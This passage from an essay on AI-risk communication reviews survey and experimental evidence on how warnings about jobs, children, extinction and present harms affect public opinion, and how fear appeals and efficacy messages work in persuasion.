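Other critics share the fear of extinction but think it makes a poor public message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want governments to guard against catastrophic AI risks but advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They argue that public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could produce laws on safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which would also help against worse dangers. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy merged into a lasting agenda called "the environment".

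They concede that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. People who fear for their jobs may also ask for retraining money or limits on automation, neither of which would do much about loss of control. Whether the plan works depends mostly on politics, but it starts from a claim about how people respond to messages, which researchers can test.

### Jobs and children beat extinction in a contest

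Trippenbach and colleagues tested that claim with MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, so they wrote 18 of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels, then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI.

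Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, so each person saw each message 3.3 times on average. Across the sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times and each theme about 10,630 times. With the simplest scoring, which runs from −1 to +1, chance alone would move a message's score by only about 0.02 in either direction. The true margin is somewhat wider because of the weighting and because the same people answered repeatedly. Any two messages appeared together in only about 625 questions, so the ranking relies heavily on indirect comparisons, but it is still precise for a poll of this size.

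Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest of all. The three messages about children scored similarly, which suggests that the theme works regardless of wording.

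The mental-health result shows how much one message can affect a theme's average. One of the theme's three messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the average, which was zero without it. Although the sample of 1,063 people is large, three messages cover only a small part of what a speaker could say about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages.

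The abstract also overstates one finding when it calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". That theme came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, and worst or second worst in most other groups. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The accompanying focus groups complicate the case for the jobs message. Participants cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who finds the jobs message the most compelling of the four may respond by taking an evening course rather than by supporting AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people what would make them act but didn't observe whether they did.

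### Why did extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The first belongs with the research on fear. The researchers call all three "inferential" because they took them from other fields and didn't test them on messages about AI.

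Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, is well established in general. Suppose an AI ability doubles every four months. After three years it will have doubled nine times and be 512 times its starting level. Someone who expects it to keep adding the amount it added in the first four months will predict 10 times its starting level. That person will find a story about superhuman AI arriving in a few years absurd, and may dismiss the warning too.

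But the MaxDiff test didn't measure how well anyone understood growth. The bias should also weaken any warning that depends on rapid progress, including warnings about jobs. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises a relevant experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different dates for the arrival of human-level AI and asked about automation. The dates included 2026, only two years after the experiment, which ran in March 2024 according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*.

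Every timeline made people more aware that automation was a risk, but only the one that put human-level AI in 2060 significantly raised their worry about losing jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports the researchers' suggestion that the later date seemed more credible. This fits the idea that people disbelieve forecasts of very fast change. It doesn't explain why warnings about jobs worked better than warnings about extinction, because here the disbelief affected a warning about jobs. One timeline had a statistically significant effect and the others didn't, which is weaker evidence that the date matters than a significant difference between the timelines would be. Opinion may also have changed since early 2024.

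The explanation based on personal reference points has a similar problem. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, so a message about a child's chatbot should hold a parent's attention better than one about machines taking over the world. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that people over 65 with adult children responded particularly strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though most people of that age have retired and have no young children at home. Non-parents also ranked the children theme second. These people may have been thinking of their grandchildren or of other people's children, but that makes the theory's definition of "self" very loose. The researchers apply the idea even more loosely to nuclear weapons, arguing that a 1983 television film about nuclear war could move the public because many viewers remembered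 the Second World War.

A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is less likely. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked 4,800 Americans in June 2024 to rate several possible effects of AI from 1 to 10. Participants rated existential risks well below immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, on how likely they were within ten years and on whether AI could cause them, but rated both kinds about equally on how significant the impact would be. Someone who thinks human extinction would be terrible but probably won't happen can prefer a message about jobs because she expects job losses, without any psychological bias.

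This explanation is also incomplete, because people's estimates may themselves result from poor intuitions about growth. But it has different implications for speakers. Better evidence might persuade people who find extinction implausible, whereas a speaker should change the subject if people can't bear to think about it.

### A message can come last and still persuade

MaxDiff has no control group that sees no messages, and its scores always average zero. Even if all 18 messages were very effective, about half would still get negative scores.

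Suppose half of the public supports a law on licensing AI models, and support rises to 60% among people who read about jobs, 59% among those who read about children, and 55% among those who read about extinction. If people were asked to pick between these messages and their choices matched the effects perfectly, the extinction message would come last, even though it raised support by five percentage points. Their choices may also not reflect the effects at all, since people may pick the jobs message because they already agree with it.

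Persuasion researchers disagree about how far to trust people's ratings of how effective a message is. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and people's attitudes after seeing the message. It concludes that the ratings are useful for planning campaigns. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that a correlation between individuals' scores can't show that messages rank the same way on perceived and actual effectiveness.

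The reply is correct. Among the readers of any one message, those who find it convincing will tend to be those who agree with it afterwards, so ratings and agreement will be positively correlated even if message A gets better ratings than message B and B changes more minds. One researcher directly compared 151 pairs of messages from 35 studies and found that the message with the better ratings was more effective only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

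Perhaps none of those pairs was about AI, but there is no obvious reason why people should be better at predicting their own reactions to AI messages. The same literature casts doubt on whether any frame has a large and dependable advantage. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed meta-analyses of many message design choices. The better option's typical advantage was a correlation of about 0.10, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in how people respond. The advantage was also inconsistent, so the option that worked better on average could well do worse in the next case.

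A campaign that can afford only one advertisement and has no time to test it should probably still focus on jobs or children, because the MaxDiff results are weak evidence but better than none. But they don't justify telling a leader who sincerely fears extinction that mentioning it is useless.

### What people think after reading about the dangers

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 815 Americans changed their opinions after reading or hearing a message. The study ran between January and May 2026 and focused mainly on wording that describes AI in human terms. Critics have long complained that saying a chatbot "thinks" or "hallucinates" leads the public to overestimate the software.

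Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages adapted from published articles. Four groups, totalling 718 people, read neutral explanations of either chatbots or recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. For each technology, one group read a version with human-like language and another read a plainer version of the same text. For example, the human-like version discussed how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

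Describing AI with verbs such as "want" made little or no difference to readers' views in a study by Hou and colleagues. With data for the two technologies combined, Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included who is to blame when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. The study covered a single reading session, so years of hearing that chatbots "want" things could still have an effect. A speaker preparing one speech probably doesn't need to worry much about these verbs.

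A fifth group of 97 people read articles on severe dangers from AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. They did become more negative about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident that testing could make AI safe (a factor of about 37). The articles apparently didn't change their views on whether AI would replace human workers. The evidence was inconclusive for views on loss of control, which the articles might have been expected to affect most.

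This part of the study is weaker than the comparison of wordings. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single reading could change opinions, and they compared the group only with itself. The two surveys also used different questions about safety testing, always in the same order, so some of the apparent loss of confidence may come from the questions. The result on society's overall prospects is more convincing because it came from a single question and the change was clear. But the articles covered both catastrophic risks and other serious harms, and it isn't known which of them changed people's opinions.

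Hou and colleagues chose alarming articles partly because an earlier experiment had found that such material changes opinions. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned Americans to read a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, or to read only a short definition. The risk article covered the everyday subjects of jobs, health care, public safety and education. Its readers rated AI's future effects on daily life 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who read only the definition. The benefits article raised the rating by 0.40 points.

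The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits didn't lower it. Readers of the risk article lost some faith in science's ability to solve problems, which could hurt a speaker who wants scientists to make AI safe. Shorter messages may have less effect. In an older experiment, 55% of people who read a one-sentence warning that AI could end humanity supported its development, compared with 58% of those who read no message.

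Random assignment makes the 2024 experiment stronger evidence than Hou and colleagues' study of alarming articles, but uneven exclusions weaken it. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but had no equivalent way to screen out careless people in the group that read only the definition. That group had 1,330 members after exclusions, while the other two had 829 and 877. The article readers who were kept may have differed from those who were removed. The risk article also combined several harms, so the experiment can't show whether jobs or surveillance made the difference.

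Only one of these studies, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), looked at a live speaker. It surveyed an audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

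Of about 180 people present, 89 completed a survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people stayed in the same probability band, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look bigger than it was.

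| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern in the table makes sense, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them. But the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just been impressed by Soares might have decided they hadn't known much before, which would create part of the pattern. The experts' apparent move in the other direction comes from two people.

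The survey is poor evidence about the general public. The audience chose to attend a talk on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No comparison group heard a different talk. People may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard for an hour, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker also co-wrote the paper. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The survey does show that an extinction message can persuade some of the people who choose to hear it, which is compatible with the same message ranking last among people who didn't.

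All three studies found that warnings change people's opinions, at least in the short term. None of them randomly assigned people to read about either jobs or extinction and then asked both groups about the same law. That comparison would test Trippenbach and colleagues' advice much better than MaxDiff can.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closest to that comparison, although they designed them to answer critics who say that doomsday talk distracts from present problems, a claim Hoes and Gilardi call the distraction hypothesis. They recruited 10,800 different people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

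Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, either all about existential risk, all about immediate risks or all about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the topic, not the style, would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various effects, how likely those effects were and how significant they would be.

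The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis held for individuals, concern about immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of those harms, with positive numbers meaning more concern. The P values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

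| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Five of the six estimates go against the distraction claim. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This effect is plausible, because a person who has just read about the end of the world might well find biased hiring software trivial by comparison. But it didn't appear in the third experiment, where it was also measured. Working back from that experiment's unadjusted P value of 0.45 gives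 a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the one in the second experiment, at least for that sample and design. The second experiment differed in that half its participants were British and each participant rated one statement of each kind rather than several.

Reading about extinction may make AI seem more powerful overall, which would explain why people in the first experiment also thought it more capable of everyday harm. Gilardi concludes that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is rightly cautious, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The headline is less accurate, because participants thought present harms more likely than a catastrophe but didn't think their impact would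 be greater.

Hoes and Gilardi have shown that ordinary readers don't stop caring about present harms after seeing five frightening headlines, but their experiments settle less of the dispute than the paper's title implies. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, whereas time and money spent on one aren't available for the other. A parliamentary committee that spends its autumn on extinction has fewer sessions for deepfakes, and a newspaper that runs a doomsday story on its front page has to move another story inside. *Nature*'s editors were worried about this kind of distraction, and so were the Lords when they warned policymakers. Testing for it would require counting hearings, articles or research grants over several years.

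In their first two experiments, they also asked participants about a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second they added questions on AI policy. The article focuses on the harm ratings, but the data are public, so others could use them as a starting point for comparing how existential and immediate headlines affect support for the petition.

### General and specific warnings

The warning that "AI can make mistakes" is accurate but gives people almost no useful information. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more specific warnings work better when people use chatbots for health information. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. A baseline group of 116 saw only the standard disclaimer at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read cards that each named a risk, explained it and gave an example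 of a bad answer. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health. Half of the versions also explained how the technology produces such errors, for instance by generating text from probabilities.

The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. The health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones, but the extra effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Explaining the technology had a slightly smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

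Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but confidence was about the same in the baseline group (3.97) and among those who read the cards (3.85). A warning that makes people more suspicious of everything a chatbot says may not help them decide whether to ask it about a rash, for example. People who knew more about AI reported more confidence after reading the cards than similar people in the baseline group, while those who disliked analytical thinking reported less. These results are exploratory, and the study measured AI knowledge with two questions.

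The effect also depended on the task. People who read the cards became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with living with a disability or illness, but they still preferred it for emotional companionship. The warnings had the least effect on this use, although Trippenbach and colleagues consider harm to children and relationships one of the most promising subjects for campaigners. The cards covered health misinformation among other risks, and a warning about emotional dependence might work better.

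The experiment probably understates the value of specific wording, because Zhou and colleagues adapted all the examples to health, including those on the "general" cards. The design also can't show whether people's trust became more accurate, since lower trust is an improvement only where people had trusted too much. Still, the study gives some direct support for concrete language, because the more specific warning had a larger effect on attitudes within a single topic.

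### How much depends on the question

Studies of framing must measure opinion with questions, which are themselves frames. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ran from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The poll drew on volunteers from online panels and had a margin of error of 4.2 points.

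The eight questions described different policies, so wording alone does not explain the 19-point range. In five of them, people chose between two approaches, and in the other three they said whether they supported a single proposal. Required review of models before release got 65% against voluntary review, and government-led standards got 62% against company-led standards. Depending on which result they quoted, a pollster could report overwhelming demand for regulation (78%) or a more modest majority (59%).

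A question about data centres gives a cleaner comparison, because the institute offered people the same local ban, in identical words, against two alternatives. When the alternative was a data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban. When it was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency standards, only 38% did. Support for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's fell further, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory standards. Many people who appear to want AI stopped would evidently prefer to have it regulated, and choose a ban when regulation isn't an option.

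The institute also found that 84% agreed with a statement about losing control of AI, but the statement claimed both that the risk is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A voter who doubts the danger but sees no harm in Congress looking into it has to choose which claim to answer. Questions that ask people to agree or disagree also tend to attract agreement, because agreeing is easier than objecting.

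The option that 78% of voters chose mentioned bioweapons and AI that evades human control, which gives some reason to doubt that the public can't engage with extreme risks. Nobody tested the same option without these dangers, so the result doesn't prove that mentioning them attracted voters, but it didn't stop most voters from choosing the option. The option also paired the dangers with a specific remedy, which voters only had to select.

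## Does frightening people help?

The safety standards option that 78% of likely voters chose in the AI Policy Institute's poll presented both a danger and a remedy. Psychologists have long argued that a frightening message needs both. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat and recommends a way to avert it. Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, proposed the best-known theory of when fear appeals work, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). Witte wanted to explain why some frightening messages persuade people while others fail or have the opposite effect.

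### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In Witte's model, a listener first judges the threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to reach her (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message. If it seems real, she becomes afraid and then judges whether the proposed response would reduce the danger (response efficacy) and whether she is able to carry it out (self-efficacy).

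A frightened listener acts on the danger if she thinks the recommended response would work and is within her power. Otherwise, she deals with her fear by denying the risk, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is a scaremonger. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applies this distinction between controlling the danger and controlling the fear to environmental risks as well as health.

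Amodei has warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. For a listener who sells furniture online, the harm would be severe, because she would lose her income for as long as the attack lasted. It could also easily reach her, and soon. Suppose the speaker then says that a bill in Congress would force companies to let outsiders test such systems, explains how a test could catch a dangerous swarm early, and gives her the phone number of her senator. She finds this convincing and calls.

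Suppose the speaker says instead that safety depends on rival companies and hostile governments agreeing to slow down together. The listener can't do anything about that, so she concludes that the AI executive is hyping his own product and stops reading news about AI. She feels better, though the danger hasn't changed. Amodei's September essay was closer to this second version, at least for readers who aren't legislators or executives.

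The model also separates being afraid from judging that a threat is serious. Witte argues that fear itself leads people to reject a message, while their judgements of threat and efficacy can lead them to accept it. On this view, a speaker should want listeners to take the danger seriously without being overwhelmed by fear.

### What hundreds of experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples, with 27,372 participants in total. The experiments showed some people a frightening message and others a milder one or none, then measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the groups differed by 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), which means that the average person shown the frightening message agreed with it more strongly than about 61% of the comparison group did.

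In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) looked more closely at what the messages said about the remedy. They used 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. The two meta-analyses share many studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

| Meta-analysis | Fear appeals compared | Effect (d) | 95% interval |
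|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Very frightening against moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The message says the response works | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | It doesn't say whether the response works | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
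| Bigsby and Albarracín | It casts doubt on the response | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | It says the response is hard to carry out | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |

Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they included a statement that the recommended response works or that people can carry it out. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening seems to add nothing, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison. Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people the response works made a difference, but telling them they could carry it out did not. They found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of statement separately and measured intentions or behaviour, so the second result is less certain.

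The table gives little support to the idea that fear backfires when efficacy is low, and Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that nobody has identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That conclusion may not hold for AI. In other areas, people can have high efficacy even when the message doesn't mention it. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung, for example, already knows that she could quit and that quitting would help. Few people know anything comparable about preventing an attack by AI agents.

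The messages that said the response was difficult are a closer match. Their estimated effect, from 575 people, was close to zero but not negative. Individual experiments have found the opposite of the intended effect. In one small study of people with bulimia, a frightening message made them less likely to seek help when it described seeking help as difficult (d = −0.60) and much more likely when it described it as easy (d = 1.40). Each comparison had only 22 people, so neither figure is reliable on its own.

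The best evidence for Witte's model comes from *Threatening communication*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok that included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) and had no reliable effect when it was low. The model predicts this difference, but it also predicts that threat will backfire when efficacy is low, which the meta-analysis did not find. Only six studies met the inclusion criteria. Earlier research found that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. So people probably defend themselves against frightening messages, but usually not enough to leave them less persuaded than if they had heard nothing.

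This evidence is mainly about health. Four-fifths of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health topics. The participants in the older meta-analysis were also young, with an average age of 23. Intentions don't always lead to action, either. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 studies, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

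### Does talk of extinction make people turn away?

Trippenbach and colleagues offered "mortality avoidance" as one reason extinction came last in their MaxDiff ranking. The idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that people organise much of their lives around avoiding thoughts of their own death. When reminded of death, people first try to push the thought away, for instance by disputing the information. Later, when death is no longer at the front of their minds, they protect their self-esteem by committing more firmly to whatever makes them feel worthwhile.

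A listener who hears that AI could kill everyone might therefore immediately call it science fiction. If he is an engineer who takes pride in building AI, he might also defend that work more strongly a week later. Extinction could be even harder to think about than ordinary death, because people take comfort in their children, their country or their work outlasting them, and extinction would end those too. But the experiments on fear appeals concern a person's own death, so nobody knows whether the theory extends to extinction.

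Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from terror management theory and rejected all of them, but their figures support the theory more than that suggests. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated two effects as different only if their 95% intervals did not overlap, and these intervals overlap slightly. That is a strict test, and a standard test on the same two figures gives a P value of about 0.02.

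The gap was larger when the message asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. The effect was −0.11 when the message mentioned death and 0.48 when it didn't, but only 24 samples contributed to that comparison. Messages that mention death also tend to cover different subjects from those that don't, and Tannenbaum and colleagues report that their regressions agreed with their original conclusion. Mentioning death may well weaken a message somewhat, at least at first, but the evidence doesn't show that it makes most messages useless.

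Two other studies partly support the theory. *Fear and Death*, a conference meta-analysis of 80 studies, found that the type of threat mattered and that the amount of fear a message aroused was unrelated to how well it persuaded. In *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model*, Witte's model predicted how people responded to threats of arrest or serious injury. When the threat was death, the outcome depended more on how closely people's sense of self was tied to the behaviour.

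Studies of AI messages count against the strongest version of the argument, that frightening people makes them deny the risk. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi asked them right after they read the headlines, when denial should have been strongest. But an experiment that gives everyone headlines to read can't detect people who would avoid the subject in everyday life.

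### Fear and hope in messages about AI

A master's student at Oxford ran the most direct test of emotional appeals about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could become catastrophic if someone misused it or people lost control of it. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

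The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale, 9% of the fear article's readers gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers also found the fear article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear. The fear article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Readers who felt more afraid were more likely to support the pause, and those who felt more hopeful were less likely to.

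The articles ranked differently on support for regulation. Participants said whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. All three articles raised support above the control group's, and the hope article raised it most. Its readers were more likely to believe that regulation would work, which explains at least part of its lead. This fits the meta-analyses, which found that messages were more effective when they told people that the response works.

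But the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that hope works better than fear. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, and the study would miss a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations about half the time. People who felt more afraid also supported regulation more, which fits poorly with Witte's prediction that fear itself makes people reject a message. The mixed article came closest to her advice to pair a threat with a remedy, but it didn't produce the highest perceived risk or the most support for regulation or the pause.

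The experiment has other limits, some of which the student acknowledges. She tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right analysis. She used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Participants read once and answered immediately. She also asked people how afraid they felt rather than assigning them to feel afraid, so those who already supported regulation may have been readier to feel fear.

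Speeches can also offer different kinds of hope. The Oxford article gave readers hope that people could reduce the danger, and only this kind is a statement about efficacy. Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" offers hope about the technology itself, which gives nobody a reason to support safety rules. Amodei offers both kinds. He writes about cures for disease in his September essay and makes the case for good choices in his November one.

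Other evidence on AI warnings is weaker. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, showed Americans and Dutch people media items about existential risk from AI. *Paper Summary*, its account of the results, reports that people who became more aware of the risk widely endorsed government regulation, though not necessarily military involvement in AI. People who are easily persuaded of a danger may also tend to like regulation, so this doesn't show that awareness produced the support. When the Observatory asked people in 2023 to list the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, over 90% didn't mention AI, so most people at that time would have stopped at the first step of Witte's model.

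In Wilson's pilot, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Asking people whether a message has changed their minds is a poor way to find out, because they can guess from the question which answer the researcher hopes for. The Oxford study's comparison with a control group is much more informative.

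### When the remedy is a law

Unlike a vaccine, which protects the person who gets it, AI regulation protects a voter only if enough other people also want it, legislators pass it, companies obey it and, for some dangers, other countries do something similar. The voter can have high efficacy at one of these steps and almost none at another. She might believe that a licensing law would greatly reduce the risk and know how to phone her senator, yet see no chance that her call will affect the vote.

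Witte's two kinds of efficacy don't capture this well. Political scientists add two others: collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed together, and external political efficacy, the belief that the government responds to people like oneself. The Oxford study measured whether people thought regulation would work. That belief may be enough to change their answer to a poll, but getting them to campaign for regulation probably requires the other beliefs too.

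The health research still suggests that explaining how a law would prevent a specific harm is likely to do more than assuring people that signing a petition is easy. Asking people to do something once, such as phone a legislator about a bill, may also work better than asking them to keep doing it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for messages that recommended a one-time action and 0.21 for those that recommended a continuing habit. But the two sets of messages differed in other ways, and results for health behaviors such as vaccination may not apply to lobbying.

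Talk of a national race lowers response efficacy, the audience's belief that a proposed action would work, whether or not the speaker means it to. If China will build dangerous AI regardless, an American law can't prevent the danger. A leader who warns of catastrophe and then says that competition leaves no alternative gives the audience no way to reduce the threat. When Bengio replied at the Security Council that the race is "the product of choices", he was in effect saying that action could work.

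Few of the classic experiments tested messages about a threat to a society instead of an individual. One that did, a 1965 experiment with 80 men, found effects of −0.52 for threats to the listener, 0.84 for threats to his family and 0.01 for threats to the nation. Each comparison had fewer than 30 men, so these figures could easily be due to chance, but the result for families fits the appeal of messages about children.

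### Climate messages, apathy and false alarms

Climate change resembles AI risk in that individuals can do little alone and the worst harms lie in the future. The psychologist Per Espen Stoknes argues that years of apocalyptic stories have produced guilt, denial and disengagement. Many people who write about AI have drawn the same lesson and want more hopeful stories.

Experiments suggest that frightening people about shared problems has little effect, not that it does harm. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 on intentions and behaviour across 11 comparisons on environmental or social issues, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 across 13 samples. Fear may change what people think about shared problems more than what they plan to do about them, which would help explain the difference, but the two analyses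 also used partly different studies. *Climate Catastrophe*, a thesis from New Zealand, notes that few studies have applied Witte's model to collective action such as protests and petitions, the kind of action AI campaigners want.

Apathy would be a response to years of warnings, but most experiments give people only one. In the Oxford study, people who read a single article, in either the fear or the hope version, said they were more likely to look for information about AI risk and talk about it, though the effects were small. Fear can do other harm even when people stay engaged. If the public has learned to distrust every video, a dishonest politician has an excuse to dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake.

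Very little direct evidence supports warning fatigue, in which people respond less as warnings pile up. Three studies in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, dating from 1969 to 1977, compared one exposure to a frightening message with several, and all three found worse results after repetition. In one, the effect fell from 0.22 after one exposure to 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. This pattern is consistent with fatigue, but none of the comparisons had more than 60 people, and samples this small could produce it by chance.

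False alarms also give people a reason to stop listening. Research on weather warnings is mixed. Some studies link frequent false tornado warnings to more casualties, while surveys of coastal residents suggest that one needless hurricane evacuation doesn't much deter people from evacuating again. Some AI alarms already look false in hindsight. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

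A warning that people act on can look like a false alarm. Governments and companies spent heavily on fixing the millennium bug, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented. If companies tighten their controls and the botnet Amodei warned about never appears, his supporters could credit the warning while his critics call it exaggerated.

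## How should leaders state probabilities and admit uncertainty?

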